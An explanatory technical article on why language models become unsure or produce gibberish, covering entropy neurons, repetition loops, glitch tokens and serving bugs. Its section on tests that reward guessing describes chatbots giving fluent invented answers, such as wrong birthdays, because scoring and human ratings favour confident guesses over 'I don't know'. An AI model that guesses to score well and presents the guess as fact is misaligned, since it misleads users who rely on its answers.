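Earlier studies of GPT-2 found final-layer neurons with very large output vectors and almost no direct influence on the logits. This was puzzling because training penalizes large weights, so a vector should stay large only if it is useful. Later work named these entropy neurons because they affect the entropy of the prediction, and Stolfo and colleagues explain how.

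The output matrix of GPT-2 Small contains the vectors w_i of all tokens and turns a hidden state of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Moving the hidden state along one of about a dozen directions barely changes any of the logits. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions.

They still affect the prediction because the network normalizes the hidden state before it computes the logits. Leaving out some details, it subtracts the mean of the numbers in the state x and divides by their standard deviation:

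h = (x − mean(x)) / sd(x)

The ignored directions count towards the standard deviation. When an entropy neuron adds a large amount in these directions, the division shrinks the rest of the state and all the logits with it, so the network in effect sets its own temperature for each token. If the standard deviation doubles, the logits in the Australian example go from 5, 4, 2, 1 and −2 to 2.5, 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. The probability of "Canberra" drops from 69.6% to 50.1%, as it does at T = 2, and the ranking stays the same.

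The researchers tested this explanation by ablating neurons, which here means setting a neuron's activation to its average. The resulting change in loss is the neuron's total effect. They then repeated the ablation with the divisor in the normalization fixed at its original value, which gives the direct effect. In GPT-2 Small, they compared six entropy neurons with 100 randomly chosen ones on 25,600 tokens of web text. The total and direct effects were nearly the same for the random neurons. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, in some cases only a small fraction of it.

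The same analysis found final-layer neurons that wrote mainly into the ignored directions in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. About 80% of these neurons' effect came through the normalization in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30–40% did in Pythia and Gemma. Training methods may explain some of this variation. A version of Pythia 160M trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, had more pronounced ignored directions than one trained without it.

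Two later studies support the role of normalization. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) examined GPT-2 models with the normalization removed. These models still had entropy neurons, but intervening on them hardly changed the loss, as expected if they act through normalization. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal state down into simpler components. Removing some components in the ignored directions changed the entropy considerably, but less so when the researchers froze the normalization scale. Removing other components in these directions had a negligible effect.

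### What the neurons do with repeated text

When a passage repeats, a model can predict the second occurrence with high confidence by copying the first. Researchers call this induction. It depends on parts of the network called induction heads, which find the earlier occurrence and raise the probability of the token that followed it.

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens again. Loss and entropy dropped sharply in the second half, and four of the six entropy neurons changed their activation substantially. When the researchers prevented one of these neurons from rising above its average activation in the first half, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, which shows that the neuron had been making the model less confident. For six-token phrases that repeated naturally in text, the reduction was up to 20%.

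Holding back confidence can reduce the training loss. In the two-token language above, 99% confidence in a token that is right 90% of the time gives a higher average loss than 90% confidence. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increased the loss when GPT-2 was right and prevented large losses when GPT-2 was confidently wrong. For example, GPT-2 wrongly gave a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

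Further tests linked the neuron to the induction heads. Switching off the most important head lowered the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. When the researchers instead replaced the head's output with its average during repetition, the neuron's activation stayed at about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mainly to repetition itself, whatever the text is. It probably does not stop the loops that greedy decoding produces in GPT-2, because it barely changes which token ranks first. With sampling, it makes escaping a loop more likely.

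*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) studied a related conflict between what a model learned in training and what the prompt claims. One prompt was "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". The small model Phi-1.5 continued with "English", but after the researchers disabled 12 entropy neurons it continued with "Japanese". Only 0.4% of the answers based on learned knowledge switched to the prompt's claim in this way, compared with 0.2% when the researchers disabled random neurons. Among answers that matched neither source, 2.5% switched, compared with 0.3%. The model always chose its most probable token (greedy decoding), so the neurons must sometimes affect which token ranks first, if only slightly.

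### Larger models and chatbots

Tighidet and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In Llama-3-8B, disabling them changed the source of the answer more often than disabling about 99% of random sets of neurons did. In Mistral-7B the figure was 91%, which is weaker evidence. Researchers do not seem to have run such tests on models with more than about 8 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot run them on commercial models whose weights are secret.

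There is less evidence on post-trained models. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, identified ten entropy neurons in each of several base models and in their post-trained versions.

| Base model | Post-trained version | Entropy neurons in common |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Chat model | 9 of 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat model | 8 of 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Intermediate model, trained only on example answers | 10 of 10 |
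| Mistral-7B | Chat model | 9 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | Intermediate model, trained only on example answers | 8 of 10 |

Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain why post-trained models differ in confidence from base models. Their comparison shows that the neurons are still present after post-training, but it covers only the neurons' weights. The same neuron could be more or less active after post-training because the layers before it have changed. Ablating these neurons in chat models could settle whether they contribute to the difference, but no such experiment appears to have been published.

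### Why word frequencies produce no sentences

If a program draws every token from the word-frequency distribution, the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' frequencies. The order of the tokens doesn't change this product, so "the capital of Australia is Canberra" is exactly as probable as the ungrammatical "Canberra the is Australia of capital".

The following 20 words show what such text looks like. They are a constructed sample, not the output of a model:

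> of harbour the was water to lantern seven and pleading the geology credit a is velvet committee for tenor arable

In this sample, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank in a vocabulary of 50,000 words. About 45% of the words come from the 100 most common, 20% from the next 900, and 35% from the rest. Nearly half of the sample is function words such as "of" and "the", and most of the rest are unrelated nouns. Text sampled at a very high temperature has far fewer function words because it consists largely of rare tokens.

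A model would write like this only if its predictions came close to the word frequencies at many positions in a row. The correlation in Pythia 410M shows that predictions move toward those frequencies, but not that they reach them. The preceding words usually still limit which words would be grammatical. After "The capital of Australia is", a model that had learned nothing about Australia could still favor city names, because they followed similar phrases in its training text. The entropy of its prediction would be high, but most words drawn from it would still give a well-formed sentence.

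### Improbable sentences and ungrammatical ones

Gibberish usually has a low probability, but grammatical sentences can too, so a low probability is not a reliable sign of bad grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky gave the classic example in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but was very improbable when he wrote it.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain the mismatch by splitting the probability of a sentence into two parts: how likely anyone is to express its message, and whether the writer makes a grammatical error. In simplified form:

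P(grammatical sentence) ≈ P(message)

P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ P(intended message) × ε / K

Here ε is the chance of an error and K is the number of different errors the writer could make. If ε is 1% and K is 10, a particular error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable. But some messages are far more than 1,000 times as common as others, so an ungrammatical version of a common message can be more probable than a correct version of a rare one.

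The paper illustrates this with GPT-2, which gave the correct sentence "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge" because people seldom write about several moons. Rare names have a similar effect. "Cordelia went to the store herself" can get a lower probability than the incorrect "He went to the store herself" because "Cordelia" is a much rarer word than "He".

Linguists isolate grammar by using minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail and mean nearly the same thing. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and the base model Llama-3-70B on English minimal pairs. The models assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in about 80% of pairs. The researchers then mixed all the sentences and tried to separate the grammatical from the ungrammatical by score alone. None of the five scores they tried had an AUROC above 0.75.

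These two results are closer than they may seem. At an AUROC of 0.75, the grammatical sentence wins 75% of random pairings, which is not far below the 80% for minimal pairs. Raw probability did worse than the best scores, partly because it penalizes long sentences. One of the two best scores was the average log-probability per token. The other also subtracts the logarithm of each token's overall frequency:

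score = average of (log p(token given context) − log f(token))

This measures how much the context adds to what word frequencies alone would predict. It corrects for rare words such as "Cordelia", but not for unusual messages made of common words.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the overlap. Evelina Leivada and colleagues have argued that people can judge a single sentence without comparing it to another, so a model that needs minimal pairs differs from people in an important way. Hu and colleagues reply that even a model with good grammar should produce the overlap, because its probabilities must also reflect how common each message is. In their English and Chinese data, the difference in log-probability between the two sentences of a pair also correlated with the difference in how acceptable native speakers found them. This supports using probability for controlled comparisons,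 but not a fixed cutoff below which a sentence counts as ungrammatical.

Hu and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models nearly always write grammatical text even though their probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences so poorly. A likely reason is that generation resembles the minimal-pair test more than the mixed one. After "The moons", the decoder chooses between continuations such as "emerge" and "emerges", and the rarity of the subject affects both equally. The full sentence can have a very low probability even if the model gives the correct verb a much higher probability than the incorrect one. The log-probabilities in a chatbot's answer will therefore be low at unusual names and unexpected but correct statements, as well as at mistakes.

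## Why an unsure chatbot usually gives a fluent wrong answer

A model that lacks a fact can still write the sentence that would contain it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for an obscure person's birthday, and the answer takes ten tokens. Nine of them are the wording, and each has a probability of 0.99. The tenth is the date, treated here as a single token, and the date the decoder picks has a probability of 0.10.

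| | Date known | Date guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each wording token | 99% | 99% |
| Probability of the date | 99% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of the ten tokens | 99% | 79% |
| Probability of the whole sentence | 90% | 9% |

The guessed date accounts for 96% of its sentence's total log-probability, but a reader who sees only the words cannot tell which of the two sentences contains the guess. The other 90% of the probability at the tenth position goes almost entirely to other dates, because little else fits after "was born on". All but one of these dates would make the sentence false while leaving it grammatical.

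Lack of knowledge leaves the nine wording tokens as they were, whereas a high temperature flattens the probabilities at all ten positions and can break up the wording too.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer in day-month form and only if it knew. It answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three have the requested form, but all are wrong, because his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call a fluent, plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. A later version of the paper, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds the question of what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude named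 an investment fund whose initials don't match. One correct answer would have been the Production Guild of Great Britain.

### Why the wording survives

Training can teach a model grammar more easily than birthdays. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, support this with a proof about base models. They compare writing with a simpler task: sorting statements into valid and false ones, when half are of each kind. Any language model can do this crudely if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. With |V| for the number of valid ones, the result is

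error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − |V| / |E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cutoff and their total probability in the training text. It is small if the model is well calibrated, as base models tend to be.

Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a good model can sort "Greetings" from "Greatings" almost without error, and the formula's minimum error rate is near zero. But a name contains no clue to a birthday. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the model can sort right dates from wrong ones no better than chance. With half the statements sorted wrongly and 364 wrong dates for each right one, the minimum error rate is close to 100%. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large because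 that reply is much rarer in the training text.

For isolated facts such as birthdays, the paper also derives a minimum error rate from the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. The exact formula subtracts correction terms that matter for small data sets. With 364 wrong dates per person and δ = 0, they lower the 20% minimum to about 8% for a million training examples and 19% for a billion. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since these appear many times in the data.

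The same theory predicts bad grammar when a model is too weak to learn the wording. Uncertainty often did show up as broken language in trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model bases its prediction only on "out of", so it can't match "her mind" or "his mind" to the subject. If the two openings are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time.

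### From repetition to invention

Some newer models fill gaps in their knowledge in another way. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) compared how models of different strength behave when they run out of facts. To create uncertainty, they wrote 95 questions with short, complete lists of answers and prompted the models to fill up to 25 numbered slots. One prompt began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", which leaves 20 slots without a correct answer. They also used 100 list questions based on Wikipedia, and a version of these with invented subjects, such as manga by a nonexistent artist called Haru Tanemura. For another test, they asked for biographies of 125 people, from very obscure to very famous.

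The models were Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3, in several sizes and, for some of them, several stages of training. Decoding was greedy unless stated otherwise. An item counted as correct or hallucinated the first time it appeared in an answer, and as repeated after that.

Small Pythia models mostly repeated the few items they had. Larger ones repeated less and produced more correct items, but also more false ones. The same shift happened during training. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, Pythia 6.9B mainly repeated itself, and with more training it increasingly gave correct or false items instead. For the invented subjects, about 15% of answers were hallucinations in models with fewer than one billion parameters, compared with over 30% in larger ones. The Pythia models never declined to answer.

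Asking for a fixed number of items favors this result, because a model that repeats itself less has to fill the remaining slots with something else. Ivgi and colleagues therefore dropped the number 25 from the prompt. From smaller to larger Pythia models, repetitions still fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list, while hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2. But these are counts, and a larger model can make more false statements even if a smaller share of its statements is false. In a 2023 study of biographies, Sewon Min and colleagues found that larger models in a family were generally more precise. The biography results in *From Loops to Oops* only partly agree, since larger Pythia models hallucinated more about obscure people.

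The paper describes the pattern as a shift from repetition to "degenerate text" and then to hallucination. Degenerate text here means text that follows a repetitive pattern or rephrases what came before, such as a list of almost identical web addresses. The sequence does not include gibberish. Even when a model went off topic, its text could be well-formed. For example, after filling a list of "halogens", one model continued with installation instructions for a computer program and a note about its license.

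After post-training, chat and instruction-tuned versions repeated less than their base models but hallucinated more on average. Llama 3 70B was an exception. Its chat version gave fewer items of every kind, because it often stopped early or changed the subject, but about the same proportion of them were hallucinations.

The researchers then told the instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could not recall more. Nearly all of them hallucinated more than they had without this instruction. The researchers gave the base models three sample lists that ended when the correct answers ran out. Pythia and OLMo barely changed, while Llama 2 and Llama 3 often moved on to a new list, although the share of hallucinated items still grew with model size.

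A higher temperature made Pythia 12B repeat itself less, but it hallucinated more and gave fewer correct items. Top-p sampling had the same effects. Sampling can miss a correct item by chance. If the item's first token has a probability of 51%, greedy decoding always picks it, but sampling at T = 1 misses it about half the time. Roig's more recent tests showed no consistent loss of accuracy, but his models could look up the answers in documents.

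### The order within one answer

The same sequence appears in reverse within a single text. When one model had to name 25 planets of the solar system, it listed the eight planets first, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, which are real objects but not planets. It filled the last 12 slots by repeating Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno. Llama 3 8B's biography of the actress Elsa Pataky began with mostly correct statements about her films, then added false details about her family, and finally repeated earlier sentences.

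To test whether this order is more than chance, Ivgi and colleagues give each item a label f: 3 for correct, 2 for hallucinated and 1 for repeated. They then calculate the share of neighboring items that follow the expected order:

ShiftScore = (number of neighboring pairs with f_(i+1) ≤ f_i) / (n − 1)

The paper prints the inequality as ≥, presumably a misprint, because that would give the highest score to the opposite order. Every combination of model and question set scored higher than random orders, with p-values below 10^-8.

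The test is less conclusive than these p-values suggest, because the score also counts pairs with equal labels. The list of planets scores 1, but the same three blocks in the opposite order would still score 0.92, and random shuffles of the labels average 0.67. A high score therefore mainly shows that items with the same label come in blocks. Part of the order follows from the definitions, since an item can't count as a repetition until it has appeared once. The individual lists show something more informative, which is that correct items nearly always come before false ones, so a reader has more reason to doubt the end of a long answer from such a model than the beginning.

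The biographies also became repetitive gradually. The researchers measured this by dividing the number of different tokens in a text by its length, so a lower score means more repetition. Wikipedia articles of up to 512 tokens typically scored 0.7 to 0.8. Biographies from weaker models dropped below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, and scores for Llama 3 8B also fell faster than those for the Wikipedia articles.

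### Why reasoning models loop

Repetition became less common as models grew and instruction data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before their final answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 words or symbols at least 20 times.

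All the models looped at low temperatures. Smaller models looped more often, and most models looped more on hard problems. OpenThinker3 1.5B, for example, looped in 51% of its answers to hard problems and 13% of its answers to easy ones at temperature 0. Its developers had trained it on the output of a larger model, QwQ-32B, a method called distillation. Overall, it looped in 30% of its answers at low temperature, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. If it had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities perfectly, it would not loop more than QwQ-32B does, so Pipis and colleagues see errors in learning as a key cause.

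They describe two ways such errors can lead to loops. In the first, the right next step is hard to recognize, while going back is easy. Suppose the teacher takes the right step with probability 1 − p and goes back with probability p. A student that can't tell the right step from n − 1 others splits 1 − p evenly among all n, but still goes back with probability p. With p = 0.3, each forward step has a probability of 35% if n = 2 and 23% if n = 3. When n is 3 or more, going back is the most probable single action, so greedy decoding goes back every time, even though the forward steps have a combined probability of 70%.

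To test this, the researchers trained a small network from scratch to find its way through graphs with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. The network learned to follow a branch but not which one to choose. With greedy decoding, it kept returning to the start and reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases, while a random choice of branch would have succeeded in 20%. On graphs with shorter branches, which made the right choice easier to learn, the loops disappeared.

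The second way requires only small errors. The researchers trained a network on paths that took one of the five branches at random, so each branch should have had a probability of 20%. The network's probabilities were slightly off, and they tended to favor the same branches each time it returned to the fork. Greedy decoding turned this slight bias into a loop. The network entered its most visited branch an average of almost 12 times per attempt, and it reached the goal in 44% of attempts. Even a moderate temperature raised the success rate to about 99%.

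Raising the temperature helps less when the errors are large. In a version of the first experiment where the training paths also explored wrong branches, the network reached the goal in 72% of cases at T = 1, and its paths were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. OpenThinker3 1.5B also stopped looping at higher temperatures but still wrote longer answers than QwQ-32B. Pipis and colleagues therefore call raising the temperature a stopgap.

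These graphs are far simpler than mathematical reasoning, and according to the paper, other causes probably contribute. Still, one example from a real model fits the first explanation. On a problem about sorting letters into pairs, OpenThinker3 1.5B kept restating how it had formed the pairs. When QwQ-32B took over just before the loop began, it made progress without getting stuck.

Once a loop begins, the model becomes more confident with each repetition, as GPT-2 did. In the graph experiment, adding loops to one training example in 1,000 was enough to cause this. The network behaved almost normally at first, but after it had gone back several times, the probability of going back again rose toward 100%. So a model can be unsure how to solve a problem and still give very high probabilities to the sentence it keeps repeating.

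### Why the model does not say "I don't know"

The calculation for loops also applies to the birthday, but here it seems to favor "I don't know" over any date. Suppose a model has learned to reply "I don't know" to 5% of such questions and to name a date in the other 95%. If it knows nothing about the person, each of the 365 dates gets a probability of about 0.26%, so "I don't know" is by far the most probable single reply.

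But the decoder chooses an opening first, without comparing whole replies. Suppose "She" has 95% probability and "I", which could begin "I don't know", has 5%. After "She was born on", only a date fits, and it is too late to abstain. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely "She", so it names a date every time.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured this first choice in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3. They collected the tokens with which the models begin replies such as "I don't know", and compared the logit of the strongest of these with that of the strongest other token:

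margin = highest logit for answering − highest logit for abstaining

A positive margin means that the model is more likely to begin an answer than an abstention. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so at T = 1 it was about 26 times as likely to begin an answer as an abstention. Across all models and questions, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

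The questions came from three sets, two of which supplied a text that sometimes lacked the information needed to answer. The margin was usually lower when a question had no answer, and it separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. Still, it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B, and in these cases the models tended to answer. Overall, though, they declined most of the unanswerable questions, which the Pythia models in *From Loops to Oops* never did.

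The researchers traced the margin to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components that push toward answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push toward abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small additional network that used these components as input was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model's own margin at deciding whether to answer. This suggests that the models contained information about which questions they could not answer but used it poorly. The result applies to questions that have no answer. A model may show fewer signs of uncertainty when an answer exists but the model has learned it wrongly.

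Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the paper, a circuit that leads to a "can't answer" reply is active by default, and familiar names switch it off. When the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact in question, the name can still switch off the circuit, and the model gives a plausible answer instead of declining. Such errors would be most likely for people who are only somewhat well known.

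In Claude, the refusal comes first and recognition removes it, while in the ten smaller models the tendency to answer builds up first and the refusal comes too late. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the models and questions were different. A question can contain only familiar names and still have no answer in the accompanying text. The Pythia models' answers about invented subjects suggest that base models lack a strong default refusal, which would then have to come from post-training.

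### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't do so more reliably because of the way developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but possibly less than for a mediocre answer with hallucinations.

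The *Nature* version shows the consequence by comparing two OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained much more often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, the penalty is t/(1 − t). A guess that is right with a probability of q then earns on average

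q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only if q is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 version says 2, which does not fit its own formula.)

| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at q = 10% | Average score at q = 60% | Average score at q = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
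| 0.75 | 3 | −2.60 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

"I don't know" always scores 0, so the birthday guess from the beginning of this section is worthwhile only under the scoring rule in the first row, which most benchmarks use.

Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. At a threshold of 0.75, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were correct. The researchers used default settings and did not intend to rank the models.

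They also tested a simple precaution: the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the precaution improved the score of every model at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

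The argument shows that the tests reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing they cause. Developers also use post-training methods that reduce hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another incentive. Many developers train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from human ratings to score answers. People often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so an invented answer can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance.

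*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether incentives matter by adding a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and learns from their scores. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and hallucinations.

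Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable. Their proof applies to calibrated base models, and a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, also argues that models can abstain when uncertain, but adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that a model could find.

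## Gibberish that has other causes than uncertainty

A chatbot usually answers in good English even when it is uncertain, so gibberish more likely has another cause. That cause may be a high temperature, but chatbots have also produced nonsense at normal settings. Other possible causes are a fault in the software that runs the model, a token that hardly occurred in its training text, training that rewarded only the final answer, or an unusual input. In all these cases, the gibberish is poor evidence of whether the model had learned the answer.

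### Faults in choosing the token

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began producing strings of words that made no sense. The decoder picks each token by its number in the vocabulary. According to OpenAI (2024), an update had introduced a bug in this step, so the model "chose slightly wrong numbers". Neighboring numbers can belong to unrelated tokens, so a small error in the number can produce a very different word.

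OpenAI's more technical explanation is that inference kernels, the small programs that run the model's calculations on graphics processors, gave incorrect results on certain hardware configurations. It is unclear from this whether the error began in the probabilities or in the random selection of tokens. Either way, a software fault caused the gibberish, so the output isn't evidence about what ChatGPT had learned.

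Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong type of server, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The other two affected the choice of tokens.

One such fault began on August 25 with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. An optimization meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that hardly fit the context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic uses top-p sampling, typically with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, but this offers little protection here because it keeps tokens with a high probability. Anthropic undid the change on September 2.

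The other fault could remove the most probable token. Before the decoder can discard the tail, it has to find the top tokens, and Anthropic used a faster, approximate search to do this. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the search returned completely wrong results. A related problem had appeared in December 2024, when parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and ranked different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the root cause. Removing it exposed the faulty search. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5, suspected it in two other models, and switched to an exact search.

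In the Australian example at T = 1, if a fault in token selection removed "Canberra", the probability of "Sydney" would rise from 25.6% to 84.2% and that of "Melbourne" from 3.5% to 11.4%. About 96% of draws would then name a wrong city, although the network had given the right one by far the highest probability. These mistakes would be fluent, so a user could easily take them for ignorance. Where only one token fits, such as in the middle of a word, the same fault would break the text.

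Anthropic's tests missed the problems, partly because Claude, unlike GPT-2, often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A single foreign word followed by normal prose in a current chatbot is therefore more likely to come from a serving fault than from a high temperature, which would affect the whole text.

Similar incidents still occur. *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026), an entry on the outage-tracking site IsDown, reports that this OpenAI model intermittently gave malformed or unexpected responses for about ten hours in August 2026. The cause was more likely the serving software than the model itself, since developers can't retrain a large model in ten hours, but this is only a guess.

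### Tokens that hardly occur in training

Developers set a model's vocabulary before training the model. Most use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of adjacent tokens into a new token. They usually run it on a smaller collection of text than the one used for training. A string that is common in the smaller collection but rare in the larger one gets its own token, which the model hardly learns to use. Researchers call such tokens glitch tokens.

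*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces several glitch tokens to their origins. The vocabulary of StarCoder2, a model for computer code, contains a long piece of "Lorem ipsum" filler because a single document repeated it to show how long variable names can be in Java. Other glitch tokens are left over from merging shorter tokens into longer ones. GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitromeFan", apparently a username, and also the fragment "TheNitrome". Whenever the full name occurs, the longer token replaces the fragment, so the model almost never encounters the fragment on its own.

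The programmer Simon Willison noted in 2023 that GPT-4, when told to repeat the string " davidjl" (with a leading space), treated it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string has its own token, possibly because a Reddit user with a similar name had posted more than 163,000 times in a forum devoted to counting.

Such errors result from how training changes a token's vectors. In most of these models, each token has an input vector, which represents it in the context, and a separate output vector, the w_i of the logit formula. If a token never appears in the training text, its input vector stays close to its initial value or shrinks towards zero, so the network gets very little information about which string the user typed. The output vector does change, because training lowers the token's logit wherever another token is correct. This pushes the output vectors of all unused tokens in a similar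 direction.

Land and Bartolo used this to find glitch tokens automatically. They took the average output vector u of tokens known to be unused and calculated how far each token's vector points away from it:

distance_i = 1 − (w_i · u) / (|w_i| × |u|)

A token with a distance near 0 looks unused. For models with separate input vectors, the researchers used the length of the input vector instead. They then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts meant to make a model repeat a string, and counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% in all of them. They could check the method on OLMo, an open model whose training text is public. Both measures correlated strongly with how often each token occurred in training, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones.

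| Model | Origin of the vocabulary | Confirmed glitch tokens | Share of the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | Built from the same text as the model | 14 | 0.03% |
| GPT-2 XL | Built for GPT-2 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | Taken over from GPT-2 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 70B | Extended from an OpenAI vocabulary | 462 | 0.36% |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | Extended from the same OpenAI vocabulary | 2,047 | 1.35% |

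Every model tested had glitch tokens, which typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. Models that reused a vocabulary made for other text tended to have the most.

### Glitch tokens in current models

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. It tested every token of ten open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, and classified 11.9% to 19.5% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens. Its definition is broader, so the higher figure does not mean that the problem has become worse. It counted a token as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. A model receives a token as a single unit without seeing its letters, so it can fail at spelling or counting even with a token that it has often seen. For 15% to 29% of the glitch tokens, the model failed only the counting test.

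The Llama results also suggest that the two studies measured different things. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 glitch tokens in Llama 3 8B, while Tang and colleagues counted 22,026 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. The larger Llama 3.1 70B had only 15,878. Rarity in training alone would not easily explain the difference between the 8B and 70B models.

Their repair experiment is more informative about what the models know. The same string can reach a model as different tokens. One model described "fort awesome" correctly as an icon library, but when the user left out the space, the string became a single glitch token and the model described a game about building forts. It knew about the library but did not recognize the name in that form. (The wrong answer was also fluent, so glitch tokens don't always produce gibberish.)

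Tang and colleagues looked for a sequence of ordinary tokens that spells the same string as each glitch token and could replace it. They did not change the model. With these replacements, an average of 85% of the glitch tokens passed all three tests. In five of the models, accuracy on questions about things whose names contained glitch tokens rose from 43.7% to 69.3%. So for at least a quarter of these questions, the models could give the right answer but had failed because of how the name was tokenized.

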